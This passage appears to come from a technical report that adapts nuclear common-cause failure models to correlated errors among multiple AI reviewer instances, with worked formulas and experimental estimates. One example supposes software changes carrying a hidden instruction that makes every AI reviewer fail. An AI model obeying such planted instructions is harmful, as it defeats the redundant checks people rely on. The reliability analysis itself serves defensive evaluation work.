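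In the other direction, the staggered alpha factors for a group of four are 1 − β, β(1 − γ), βγ(1 − δ) and βγδ. For a group of three, the last two are replaced by their sum, βγ. Dividing each staggered factor by the number of failures it represents (1, 2, 3 or 4) and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the non-staggered factors.

Both sets of counts from the million changes give β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.15%, provided the analyst uses the matching formula. An analyst who puts the company's full counts into the staggered formula gets 0.085%, a little over half the correct value. Putting the auditor's counts into the non-staggered formula gives 0.28%.

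Plant analysts can't always tell which formula applies, because the industry's failure records don't include how each plant ran its tests. Degonish considers emergency diesel generators that failed to start. The data contain one complete common-cause event and about 145 independent failures. For a pair of generators, that makes β about 0.7% if the plants tested them one at a time and about 1.4% if they tested them together. Degonish treats the tests as staggered, because plant rules require a check of the other generator within 24 hours when one is found inoperable.

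Choosing between the staggered and non-staggered formulas is usually easier for AI, since testers know how they ran the test. A test that puts each demand to every instance is non-staggered, as was the evaluation by Bhardwaj and colleagues. Their 90% figure for joint failures is a non-staggered α_2, so it corresponds to a β of about 0.95. Spot checks on a live system are more like staggered tests. The NRC handbook gives the staggered formula, so anyone who copies it for a simultaneous test of AI instances will underestimate the shared failures.

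The handbook's example has three diesel generators, each with a 2.7% chance of failing to run for as long as the plant needs it. The alpha factors are 0.986, 0.011 and 0.0035, which make β about 0.015. The probability that failures involving a shared cause disable all three generators is about 1 in 10,000. If one generator has failed, the probability that the other two have also failed, again counting only combinations with a shared cause, is about 0.4%. The same conditional probability would be about 90% for three AI instances with β = γ = 0.95.

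This affects what an analyst can learn from a later success. NRC analysts do not reduce the 0.4% when tests show that the other two generators work, because they would expect this result even if the danger were real. With β and γ set to 0.95, an analyst would be surprised to see the other two instances succeed on a demand that the first failed, and several such successes would be good evidence that the parameters are too high.

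### What happens as β approaches one

In the beta-factor model, as β approaches 1, Q_1 shrinks to zero and the shared failure probability grows to Q_t. At β = 1, the system fails exactly as often as one component, regardless of the number of instances or the voting rule. An analyst who is confident that β is 1 doesn't need the model and can represent all the instances as a single box in the fault tree.

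The MGL and alpha-factor models don't collapse in this way. In the MGL model, a β of 1 means that no instance ever fails alone, and γ still sets the probability that all three fail rather than just two. The table gives the probability that the majority vote fails when each instance fails on 1% of demands.

| β | Beta-factor model | MGL, γ = 0.95 | MGL, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
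| 0.5 | 0.51% | 0.52% | 0.63% |
| 0.95 | 0.95% | 0.97% | 1.19% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.03% | 1.25% |

With β = γ = 0.95, Q_1 is 0.0005, Q_2 is 0.00024 and Q_3 is 0.0090. The vote fails with probability 0.0097, so the company has paid for three instances and has a system barely more reliable than one. The corresponding non-staggered alpha factors are 0.13, 0.06 and 0.80. The first means that on 13% of the demands that produce any failure, one instance fails and the other two outvote it. A tester who saw those corrections in a log might easily overestimate how much the vote helps.

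Some values in the last column are above 1%, which means the vote is wrong more often than a single instance. For example, if failures always came in pairs, the vote would be wrong on 1.5% of demands, but each instance would be wrong in only two thirds of those cases, or 1% of demands.

Identical copies of one model can't reach that extreme if they answer separately. Each copy has the same probability θ of failing on a particular demand. A β of exactly 1 requires that no copy ever fails alone, which is possible only if θ is 0 or 1 on every demand, and then γ is 1 as well. At β = 0.95, γ must be at least about 0.63. A γ well below this limit in test results would suggest that the instances were not identical or did not answer separately. The vote does worst relative to a single copy when θ is 0.75, where the majority is wrong 84% of the time, one eighth more often than a single copy.

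### Symmetry

Each model assigns the same Q_2 to every pair in a group. Rausand lists the assumptions behind this: all components have the same constant failure rate, every combination of k failures is equally likely, and removing some components doesn't change the failure probabilities of the rest.

Copies of an AI model that receive the same prompt and demand, and answer without seeing one another's work, meet these conditions better than pumps do. The copies differ only through random sampling. Their failure rate is constant only as an average over demands, but on any one demand it is the same for every copy.

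Other arrangements break the symmetry. When one instance writes code and another reviews it, they have different failure rates. When a lead agent directs several others, its mistakes reach all of them, while a mistake by one of the others may not spread at all. If instances debate before they vote, each answer becomes part of the others' context, so removing an instance changes how the remaining ones behave.

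Coupling can also be stronger between some members of a group than others. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, give an example with three pumps. Pumps 1 and 2 share a maintenance team and a location, while pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure. O'Connor and Mosleh estimate a separate factor for each of these couplings and add up those that apply to each pair. About 3.9% of failure events affect pumps 1 and 2 together, and 0.1% affect pumps 1 and 3. The ordinary alpha-factor model can't represent this difference because it assumes that every pump shares every coupling factor.

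Unequal probabilities for the pairs may not matter in a majority vote. Suppose reviewers A and B run on the same server and C does not, so that a shared cause hits A and B alone with probability 0.00065 and each of the other pairs with probability 0.00005. The three pairs add up to 0.00075, as they did in the symmetric example, so the vote fails just as often. But the symmetric model is wrong if the company drops C and lets a flaw through only when both A and B miss it. The shared part of the failure probability is then 0.00065 + 0.0005 = 0.00115, while the symmetric model would give 0.00025 + 0.0005 = 0.00075.

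Unequal failure rates matter most when β is high. If A fails on 0.5% of demands, B on 1% and C on 1.5%, the average is still 1%, and a beta-factor model with β = 1 predicts that all three fail together on 1% of demands. That is impossible, because A fails on only 0.5%. The prediction for the majority vote would still be right if the failures overlapped as much as possible, since B and C would then fail together on 1% of demands.

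O'Connor and Mosleh also note that these models assume every cause of failure can spread through the group. But if one reviewer goes wrong because of an unlucky sample, the others are no more likely to fail, whereas a misleading comment in the code could mislead them all. Ma and colleagues describe causal alpha factors, which keep a separate set of ratios for each type of cause. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α_2 in a group of two is about 1.1% over all causes but 3.5% when the cause is environmental. NRC staff generally advise against using these factors to assess real events, partly because the recorded causes often don't match the problems that inspectors find at plants. A company testing its own AI reviewers could reduce this mismatch by defining the causes before it starts, but it would need many more failures to estimate the ratios for each cause.

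### Small probabilities

The system formulas add up the probabilities of events that can overlap. The term 3Q_1² counts a demand three times if all three instances fail independently on it. The exact probability that at least two of three independent instances fail is 3Q_1² − 2Q_1³. If each instance fails on 1% of demands, 3Q_1² is too high by less than 1% of the exact value. At 30%, it gives 27% instead of 21.6%, and at 60% it gives 108%, which is impossible for a probability.

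Dividing Q_t into parts has a similar weakness. Suppose an instance fails on 60% of demands and β is 0.5, so the analyst enters an independent event and a shared event, each with a probability of 30%. A fault tree treats the two events as independent of each other, so both sometimes occur on the same demand. The modeled instance therefore fails on 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of demands instead of 60%.

Diesel generators rarely fail often enough for this to matter, but AI instances may when the task is near the limit of the model's ability or when an attacker deliberately chooses demands that the model handles badly.

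The largest error comes from counting coincidental failures as common-cause failures. Plant analysts read the report of each multiple failure and judge how likely it is that the components shared a cause, but an automated test of AI instances normally only counts how many were wrong. Suppose three independent instances each fail on 30% of demands. When A fails, at least one of the others also fails 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²) by chance. A tester who calculates alpha factors from the counts and converts them will report β = 0.51, even though the instances share no causes. The majority formula then gives 28% instead of 21.6%, because it includes the coincidences once in Q_2 and Q_3 and again in 3Q_1².

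For a pair of instances, the analyst can correct for failures that coincide by chance. If p is the probability that the second instance fails when the first does, the correlation between their failures is (p − Q_t)/(1 − Q_t). This is 0 for independent instances, however often they fail, and close to β when failures are rare. For a larger group tested together, the tester can count the demands on which the majority was wrong, without using a formula.

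### Choosing between the models

Rausand calls the beta-factor model the most commonly used common-cause model. It is the preferred model in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. It needs only one number beyond Q_t, and that number is easy to explain to a manager. According to the NRC handbook of December 2025, US nuclear plant operators have replaced it with the MGL model in most of their risk assessments, though it may still be useful when data are scarce or a simple approach is enough. The US standard for such assessments mentions it only in connection with the lowest capability category.

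The NRC's own plant models use alpha factors, and operators use either alpha factors or the MGL model. Alpha factors are the easiest to estimate because they come straight from counts of events. MGL parameters are harder to estimate directly, so analysts normally calculate them from alpha factors. But MGL parameters are easier to interpret. "If one reviewer misses a flaw, there is a 10% chance that another misses it too" is clearer to most people than a list of event fractions.

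AI instances are another reason to avoid the beta-factor model. Model B from the first section fails one time in ten on its difficult demands, so when one instance fails, a second also fails 10% of the time. A tester who measured this on pairs would set β at 0.1, and the beta-factor model would then give a failure probability of 0.12% for a majority vote of three, less than half the true 0.28%. Testing three instances at a time would give β = 0.19 and γ = 0.05, and the MGL model would then give 0.30%. This is slightly too high because the calculation counts some coincident failures twice.

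The beta-factor model fails here because Model B's shared failures nearly always involve two instances rather than three. This is typical of an AI model for which certain demands are difficult but not impossible. A company with three reviewers should therefore test them three at a time, calculate non-staggered alpha factors from the counts, and convert them to β and γ when reporting the result. A full alpha-factor or MGL model of m instances needs m − 1 parameters in addition to Q_t, which is manageable for three or four reviewers but impractical for a thousand.

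## Extending the models to large numbers of instances

Common-cause groups in a nuclear plant usually have two to four components, but a company can start a thousand instances of an AI model in minutes. A group of that size would require 999 parameters. The fault tree also needs an event for every possible set of failed instances, which means 7 events for three instances, 4,095 for twelve and more than a million for twenty.

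Failure records contain too few large failures to fit the two models to large numbers of instances. To estimate α_7, for example, an analyst needs events in which exactly seven components failed, and such events are very rare. Mankamo (2017), in *Extended Common Load Model*, puts the models' practical limit at about ten components. Beyond that, they have more parameters than analysts can estimate from the data.

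Mankamo's main example is a set of relief valves at Olkiluoto 1 and 2, two Finnish reactors. Ten of the valves have electromagnetic pilots, small valves that open the main ones. To bring the reactor's pressure down quickly, eight of the ten pilots are triggered and at least four of those must work, so depressurization fails if five fail. While one electrical supply is out for maintenance, only six pilots can act, and three failures are enough to prevent depressurization. MGL and alpha-factor parameters change with the size of the group, so the analyst would need a new set for each case.

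Mankamo calls a model subgroup invariant if the same parameters apply to the whole group and to any part of it. A company with ten AI reviewers would want this property because some will occasionally time out and leave only six or eight votes.

### Mapping data from small groups to larger ones

The NUREG/CR-5485 guide gives formulas for applying data from groups of one size to groups of another. The analyst first writes an impact vector for each past event, listing the probabilities that none, one, two or more components failed. Adding up the vectors gives a count of events for each number of failed components, and the analyst then converts these counts to the new group size.

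Converting failure data to a smaller group only requires counting combinations. If two of three reviewers fail, for example, a randomly chosen pair contains both failures one time in three. Converting to a larger group requires a guess about whether the added components would also have failed. If the cause was a lethal shock, which disables every component in a group of any size, a failure of both components in a pair becomes a failure of all three in a group of three. For other shared causes, the analyst has to estimate the probability p that the cause would also have disabled one more component.

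Suppose a company tests two reviewers on 10,000 software changes. Exactly one reviewer gives a wrong verdict on 570 changes, and both do on 215. The formulas imply that, with a third reviewer, all three would be wrong on 215p changes and exactly two would be wrong on 570p + 215(1 − p).

| p | Exactly two of three fail | All three fail | Majority fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 286 | 43 | 3.3% |
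| 0.4 | 357 | 86 | 4.4% |
| 0.6 | 428 | 129 | 5.6% |

The answer depends heavily on p, which has to be guessed because the test of pairs did not measure it. The guess matters even more in larger groups. Going from two reviewers to a thousand multiplies the probability by p another 998 times, so the chance that all of them fail is practically zero unless the analyst has classed some of the failures as lethal shocks. Mankamo also warns of the opposite error, since it can be unrealistically pessimistic to assume that a complete failure of a small group would also have been complete in a large one.

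### Shocks and loads

In the binomial failure rate model, which Rausand and Lundteigen credit to Vesely (1977) in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, shocks hit the group at random times. In each shock, every component fails with probability p, independently of the others. Components can also fail on their own between shocks. The number of parameters does not depend on the number of components.

In one worked example, a shock hits a group of three channels once every 100,000 hours on average, and each channel independently has a 20% chance of failing when it does. A shock disables all three channels 0.8% of the time (0.2³) and at least two of them 10.4% of the time. A system that needs two working channels therefore fails from shocks 13 times as often as one that needs only one. The beta-factor model would give both systems the same rate of shared failures.

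A fuller version of the model adds lethal shocks. For AI instances, an ordinary shock is a difficult demand, and a lethal shock is a demand on which every instance fails. Model B from the first section, which fails one time in ten on a tenth of demands, is a binomial failure rate model with p = 0.1. Suppose that another 0.1% of software changes contain a hidden instruction that makes every instance fail. If ten instances review each change, all ten fail on 0.1% of changes because of the hidden instruction, and on only about one change in 100 billion because of ordinary difficulty.

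The frequency of shocks is hard to estimate because, as Rausand and Lundteigen note, the analyst also has to count the shocks that cause no failure. Three instances of Model B all handle 73% of the difficult demands without failing, so a tester who ran each demand three times would not notice most of them. With thirty runs of each, the tester would miss only about 4%. The model's other weakness is that every non-lethal shock has the same p. Mankamo finds that groups of more than ten components seem to need at least two kinds of non-lethal shock, which gives the model at least six parameters.

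Mankamo's common load model, first published in 1977, allows shocks of any severity. On each demand, all components face the same load, and a component fails if the load exceeds its own resistance. If the resistances are nearly equal, a load that makes one component fail will probably make the others fail too, but if they vary widely, only one or two may fail. The chance that a specific set of k components fails is the average of F(x)^k over all possible loads x, where F(x) is the chance that a component's resistance is below x.

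The extended version has four parameters, two for ordinary loads and two for rare extreme loads, such as those from a design fault or a systematic maintenance error. Mankamo fitted it to the ten pilots at Olkiluoto, using 34 tests and demands with about 13 failures. Each pilot failed on 4% of demands, and extreme loads caused 7.5% of those failures. But all ten pilots would fail together on about 0.11% of demands, and extreme loads would cause 96% of those joint failures. An analyst who fitted only the ordinary loads would underestimate the probability of all ten failing together by a factor of about 30.

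Such estimates are very uncertain. Mankamo's 90% range for the chance that at least five of eight pilots fail is about 0.1% to 1.3%. The model extends to much larger groups, and analysts have used it for sets of up to about 160 reactor control rods.

### A failure rate for each demand

In both the binomial and common load models, all components have the same probability of failure on a given demand, and they fail independently given that probability. For AI instances, this probability is the per-demand failure rate, θ, which is the fraction of runs that would fail if the model ran many times on that demand. One software change may have a θ of 0.1% and another a θ of 70%.

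Eckhardt and Lee (1985) introduced this idea for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. They considered, for each input, the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on it. If the teams work separately, their programs fail independently on any one input. But some inputs are hard for every team, so over all inputs the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Engineers had hoped that using separate teams would make the failures independent over all inputs.

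*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own θ for each input, and the chance that both programs fail is the average, over inputs, of the product of the two θs. Joint failures can be rarer than under independence if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This can't happen with copies of one model, because they all have the same θ for each input.

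The independence assumption is safer for AI instances, which differ only through random sampling, than for teams of programmers, who may have learned from the same textbooks. But θ has to cover everything else the instances share, so if three reviewers look up the same out-of-date page, that page counts as part of the demand. The model doesn't apply if the reviewers read one another's answers before voting.

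Apart from that, the model allows almost any pattern of failures. De Finetti's theorem shows that if the members of a group are interchangeable and the group could grow without limit, their failures must have this form for some distribution of θ. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* notes that for a finite number of samples the form is an assumption. That assumption is mild for AI instances, since a company can always start another copy.

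On a demand with failure rate θ, the chance that exactly k of n instances fail is the ordinary binomial probability. Averaging it over demands gives:

P(k of n fail) = average of C(n, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k instances out of n. The chance that all n fail is the average of θ^n. For a single instance, this is the average of θ, which is Q_t. For two instances, it is the average of θ², which equals Q_t² plus the variance of θ. The variance is therefore exactly what an analyst leaves out by assuming independence. Dividing it by its largest possible value gives the within-demand correlation:

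ρ = variance of θ / (Q_t × (1 − Q_t))

ρ is 0 if θ is the same on every demand, and 1 if, on any given demand, the model either always fails or never fails. The three models in the first section all fail on 1% of demands, but ρ is 1 for Model A, 0.09 for Model B and 0 for Model C.

The average of θ^k doesn't depend on how many other instances are running, so the model is subgroup invariant. An analyst who knows how θ varies can calculate the probability of system failure for any number of instances and any voting rule.

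### A worked example with the Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is a convenient description of how θ varies. It is a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, use it for repeated samples from one language model. The parameters determine the mean and the correlation:

Q_t = a / (a + b)

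ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

Suppose each reviewer fails on 5% of software changes and ρ is 0.4. Then a + b = 1/0.4 − 1 = 1.5, so a = 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 and b = 1.425. With these values, θ is below 1% on about 74% of changes and above 50% on 2.9% of them, so most of the model's failures come from a small number of hard changes.

A simple rule gives the chance that the next instance fails on a change. If j of the i instances run so far have failed, the chance is (a + j)/(a + b + i):

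- The first instance fails with probability 0.075/1.5 = 5%.
- If it fails, the second fails with probability 1.075/2.5 = 43%.
- If both fail, the third fails with probability 2.075/3.5 = 59%.

Each failure makes it more likely that the change is a hard one, which raises the chance of another failure. Two instances both fail on 0.05 × 0.43 = 2.15% of changes, and three all fail on 0.0215 × 0.593 = 1.27%. The first two fail and the third works on 0.0215 × 0.407 = 0.875% of changes. Each of the three is equally likely to be the one that works, so exactly two fail on three times that, or 2.63%. A majority of three is therefore wrong on 2.63% + 1.27% = 3.9% of changes.

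For larger groups, software can use the general formula, in which B is the beta function, available in most statistics packages:

P(k of n fail) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

The earlier test of two reviewers on 10,000 changes matches this example, since 215 is 2.15% of 10,000. According to the Beta model, with a third reviewer, 263 changes would have had exactly two failures and 127 would have had three. No single value of p gives both numbers, because the third reviewer's chance of failing is 31% if one of the first two has failed and 59% if both have, and the mapping formulas use the same p for both cases. Setting p at 0.6 gives nearly the right number of triple failures but 428 double failures instead of 263.

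As the previous section showed, β depends on the size of the group. In this case, it is 0.43 for a pair. In a group of three, if the first instance has failed, the second works with probability 0.57, and if it does, the third works with probability 0.69. The probability that both work is therefore 0.39, so β is about 0.61.

| Instances | β | All fail | Majority fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 2.15% | not applicable |
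| 3 | 0.61 | 1.27% | 3.90% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.65% | 3.55% |
| 11 | 0.89 | 0.22% | 3.22% |
| No limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0% | approaches 2.90% |

If an analyst measures β = 0.43 on pairs and uses it in the beta-factor model for a group of three, the model predicts that the majority fails on 2.4% of changes, well below the correct 3.9%. For a group of ten, the same β gives a 2.15% chance that all the instances fail, more than eight times the correct 0.25%. Using β from one group size for another can therefore make the system look too safe or too dangerous, depending on the voting rule. Q_t and ρ, or a and b, are better to report because they stay the same for every group size.

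A thousand instances give 50 wrong verdicts on average, whether they all review the same change or each reviews an unrelated one, but the spread is very different. With unrelated changes, the number will nearly always fall between 30 and 70. With a single change, there is about a 60% chance that no instance fails and a 2.9% chance that more than half do. An operator who has watched a long run of unanimous correct verdicts could easily underestimate how many instances will fail on the next hard change.

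### What happens as a vote grows

Adding instances makes the outcome of a vote on a given demand more certain, whether that outcome is right or wrong. On a demand with θ = 0.4, the majority is wrong 35% of the time with three instances and about 2% of the time with 101. On a demand with θ = 0.6, the figures are 65% and 98%.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* proves that as the number of voters grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of demands with θ above one half, plus half the share with θ exactly one half. In the Beta example this limit is 2.9%, so an unlimited number of reviewers would remove less than half of a single reviewer's 5% failure rate. Eleven reviewers reduce the rate to 3.2%. A large enough vote would remove practically every failure in Model B, where θ is never more than 0.1, but none in Model A.

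This limit can be too pessimistic when there are several possible wrong answers and the system accepts the most common answer. Suppose 60% of an instance's answers to a question are wrong, split equally among three mistakes. In a large vote, the right answer then gets 40% and each mistake gets 20%, so the right answer wins. Yu and colleagues prove that counting every wrong answer as a vote for the same mistake never makes the system look better than it is. When reviewers can only approve or reject, only one wrong verdict is possible, so the limit applies unchanged.

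Yu and colleagues also summarise the value of extra samples as an effective sample size, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.4, ten instances count as 2.2 and a thousand count as 2.5. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 32 samples already reached 96–98% of the maximum for each of three model families. The formula helps decide when to stop adding instances, but it doesn't give a failure rate. It describes how much the share of wrong votes varies from demand to demand, and a vote fails only when that share passes one half. Three independent instances that each fail on 5% of demands would produce a wrong majority on 0.7%, while the limit for the correlated reviewers is 2.9%.

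### What a correlation between pairs leaves open

The Beta distribution is an assumption that tests on pairs of instances can't confirm. Such tests give only Q_t and ρ, and very different distributions of θ can have the same values of both. For example, all three rows in the table have Q_t = 5% and ρ = 0.4.

| How θ varies | Both of two fail | All of three fail | All of ten fail | Majority of three fails | Very large majority fails |
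|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% on 11.6% of demands, 0% on the rest | 2.15% | 0.92% | 0.0025% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Beta distribution | 2.15% | 1.27% | 0.25% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| 100% on 2.1% of demands, 3% on the rest | 2.15% | 2.06% | 2.06% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

Testing two instances on every demand would not distinguish these models, yet the chance that all of ten instances fail is about 800 times higher in the last row than in the first. The order is reversed for a majority vote of three instances, which is wrong most often in the first row. For a given number of failing pairs, the vote is wrong least often when the pairs fall on the same few demands, because a demand on which all three instances fail accounts for three failing pairs but produces only one wrong vote.

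*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* gives a bound on how often a very large vote can fail when an analyst knows only Q_t and ρ:

ρQ_t(1 − Q_t) / (ρQ_t(1 − Q_t) + (0.5 − Q_t)²)

For the reviewers, the bound is 0.019/(0.019 + 0.2025), or 8.6%. A vote among a very large number of reviewers could therefore be wrong more often than a single reviewer if θ were just above one half for the hard changes. The bound is more useful when the correlation is low. In the paper's illustration, with a failure rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12, the limiting error rate is at most 3.1% for any distribution of θ.

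The Beta model can also underestimate the chance that every instance in a large group fails. It assigns zero probability to demands on which θ is exactly 1, so this chance keeps falling as the group grows, from 0.25% for ten instances to 0.01% for a hundred and 0.0004% for a thousand. But an AI model may well face demands on which every copy fails, for example because they depend on a fact that was missing from its training data. An analyst can allow for these by adding a separate all-fail event, which works like the lethal shock in the binomial model and has much the same purpose as Mankamo's extreme loads.

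Suppose every instance fails on the same 0.5% of changes, and a Beta distribution describes the failure probability on the rest, with a and b adjusted so that Q_t and ρ are still 5% and 0.4 overall. Ten instances then all fail on 0.61% of changes, instead of 0.25% with a Beta distribution alone. A thousand instances all fail on 0.5% of changes, which is more than a thousand times the figure with a Beta distribution alone.

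Testing can't easily show whether such demands exist. If θ is 0.99, ten runs will all fail 90% of the time, and that result can't be distinguished from the one expected if θ were 1. But a thousand instances would all fail on only about one in 23,000 such demands. Ten runs per demand therefore give little evidence about what a thousand instances would do. For a system that fails only when every instance fails, the cautious choice is to assume that every instance will fail on any demand where all ten runs failed.

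## Estimating the parameters from repeated and paired runs

A tester can run an AI model on the same demand many times, and so can estimate the parameters of the previous two sections from an experiment instead of failure records.

### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Choose demands that match the system's real work, and fix the model version, prompt, tools and sampling settings.
2. Run two or more instances on each demand, without letting any of them see another's answer.
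3. Grade the answers and record how many instances failed on each demand.
4. Count the demands with exactly one failure, exactly two, and so on, and convert the counts to alpha factors and β with the non-staggered formulas.
5. Resample whole demands to find out how much the results could vary by chance.

The first step is the easiest to get wrong, because both Q_t and ρ depend on the mix of demands. Suppose a code reviewer fails on 90% of runs for hard software changes and 1% of runs for other changes, and 0.5% of real changes are hard. Each reviewer then fails on 1.4% of real changes, and ρ is 0.28. To collect failures faster, the tester builds a test set in which half the changes are hard. On that set, each reviewer fails on 46% of changes and ρ is 0.80. These two figures don't apply to the live system, but the tester can correct them by weighting each change according to how common its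 kind is in real use.

In the second step, each run must be fresh. Some servers store answers and return the stored copy when they receive the same request again. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, imitated this on 128 mathematics problems by repeating each fresh answer three times. The first two runs then always agreed, which would put β at exactly 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn of a mistake with the same effect. Their log gives every agent the role "worker", so an analysis that identifies agents by role compares an agent with itself. A tester who measures a β of exactly 1 should check for errors like these before accepting the result.

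Running more instances than the system will use often helps. Suppose the system will use three reviewers, and a tester runs five on a change and two fail. The five reviewers form ten possible groups of three, of which one has no failures, six have one and three have two. The change therefore contributes 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 to the counts for zero, one, two and three failures. These fractions form an impact vector that comes from counting rather than an analyst's judgement.

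### Two agents on 6,000 missions

Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment provides the counts for a worked example. Their missions came from six generators of retail and financial tasks, such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy and checking a watchlist. A program graded the results against fixed rules, so no AI grader could introduce correlated mistakes. The first agent, always mistral-small-24b, handed its work to a second agent. The researchers ran 6,000 missions with each of three models as the second agent.

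| Second agent | Both fail | Only the first fails | Only the second fails | Neither fails | α_2 | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b (same model) | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ministral-8b (same vendor) | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| gemma-3-12b-it (different vendor) | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

In the first row, at least one agent failed on 2,418 missions. Both failed on 2,177 of these and only one failed on 241, so α_2 is 0.90 and α_1 is 0.10. The non-staggered formula for a pair gives β = 2α_2/(α_1 + 2α_2) = 0.95. Counting individual failures gives the same number, because the two agents had 4,595 failures between them and the other agent also failed in 4,354 of those.

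To estimate the uncertainty in α_2, the researchers drew 6,000 missions at random from the original 6,000, allowing repeats and keeping both agents' results for each mission together. They recalculated α_2 and repeated the process 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the estimates ranged from 0.889 to 0.912, which corresponds to a β between 0.94 and 0.95.

That narrow range accounts for chance variation in which missions came up, but not for the choice of six kinds of task. If a model nearly always failed on two of the six kinds and hardly ever on the others, it would fail on about a third of missions, and the failures of two instances would be almost perfectly correlated. A company whose work was more varied might measure a much lower β with the same model. The researchers also capped each answer at 160 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have made both agents fail on some missions for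 reasons unrelated to their weights.

The last row of the table shows that little of the overlap depends on shared weights. With a different vendor's model in the second position, β was still 0.89. The two models may have failed together because some missions are hard for any model of this size, because they learned similar habits from similar training data, or because the first agent passed its errors to the second.

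To rule out the last explanation, the researchers also ran arrangements without a handoff. In one, three workers attempted each mission separately and a program took the result that two of them agreed on. Pairs of workers with the same model had an α_2 of 0.83 to 0.85, equivalent to a β of 0.90 to 0.92. When a different vendor's model replaced one worker, α_2 fell to about 0.64 and β to about 0.78. Replacing the model changed β about twice as much as it did with the handoff, but most of the overlap remained.

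Because two of the three workers ran mistral-small-24b in every version, the overlap between those two should have stayed the same when the third worker changed. It did in all fifteen comparisons, so a change in the tasks or servers during the test probably didn't cause the differences.

### Removing the coincidences

The β of 0.95 includes many joint failures that would have happened by chance. The first agent failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would still have failed on 14.6% of missions, and the same calculation would have given a β of 0.38.

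The correction from the section on the three models, (p − Q_t)/(1 − Q_t), removes failures that coincide by chance. Here p is 0.948 and the average failure rate Q_t is 0.383, so the correlation ρ is about 0.92. For the pair from different vendors, it is 0.82. Bhardwaj and colleagues' statistics imply that, without a handoff, each worker failed on about 39% of missions. This makes ρ about 0.84 for two instances of the same model and roughly 0.66 for models from different vendors, if those models fail about equally often.

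An analyst who only wants to know about the tested arrangement doesn't need the parameters. Both agents failed on 36.3% of missions, so a system that needed only one of them to succeed would have failed at the same rate. A single agent fails on about 38%, so the second agent adds almost no reliability. The parameters are useful for predicting untested arrangements, and at these failure rates those predictions should start from ρ rather than β.

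### Measurements on other tasks

Other researchers have found weaker correlations. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, reanalysed logs from 2024 in which two of Meta's Llama 3 models attempted each mathematics problem up to 10,000 times. The problems came from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition questions. The last column below shows the chance that a second run fails after the first has failed, calculated from the other figures as Q_t + ρ(1 − Q_t).

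| Problems | Model | One run fails | ρ | 95% range for ρ | β for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B | 7% | 0.41 | 0.24–0.54 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 23% | 0.47 | 0.40–0.54 | 0.59 |
| MATH | Llama-3-70B | 52% | 0.61 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.81 |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B | 73% | 0.48 | 0.41–0.55 | 0.86 |

The first and last rows have similar values of ρ, but β is nearly twice as high in the last row. Most of that difference comes from failures that coincide by chance.

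The range in the first row is wide even though the model ran thousands of times on every problem. More runs on a problem make the estimate of that problem's failure rate more precise, but they give no information about problems outside the test. The effective sample size from the previous section is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), so 10,000 runs on one problem at a ρ of 0.41 give about as much information about the average failure rate as 2.4 independent runs. Bay and Yearick therefore recommend about 1/ρ runs per problem, or roughly two at these correlations, and using the rest of the budget for more problems.

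Suppose the company can run its code reviewer 10,000 times, and the reviewer fails on 5% of changes with a ρ of 0.4. With two runs on each of 5,000 changes, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 0.26 percentage points. With a hundred runs on each of 100 changes, it is 1.4 points, over a quarter of the failure rate.

Bay and Yearick also tested the previous section's assumption that each demand has a fixed failure rate θ. They used another log, in which a small Llama model answered 500 MATH problems 256 times in each of five separate sessions. If conditions in a session affected all its runs, a problem's failure rate would vary between sessions by more than chance would explain. The correlation from this source was only 0.0007, compared with 0.40 from differences between problems. For this model at fixed settings, θ therefore depends on the problem and hardly at all on when the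 tester runs it. θ could still change if a provider updates its model between sessions without announcing it.

The tester should keep the answers as well as the grades, because grades alone can overstate how often a vote would fail. In the same log, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, so a calculation based on grades alone predicts that a very large vote would fail on 80%. But because the wrong answers were scattered, the model's most common answer was right on 45% of problems, and a system that accepts the most common answer would fail on 55%.

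Agents that search documents and use tools show a similar range. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires facts from several documents. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per task for structured tasks and 32 or more for complex reasoning. The advice to use about two runs still holds for a company, because it can usually improve its estimate by finding more of its own demands, whereas a benchmark has a fixed number of tasks and can only add runs.

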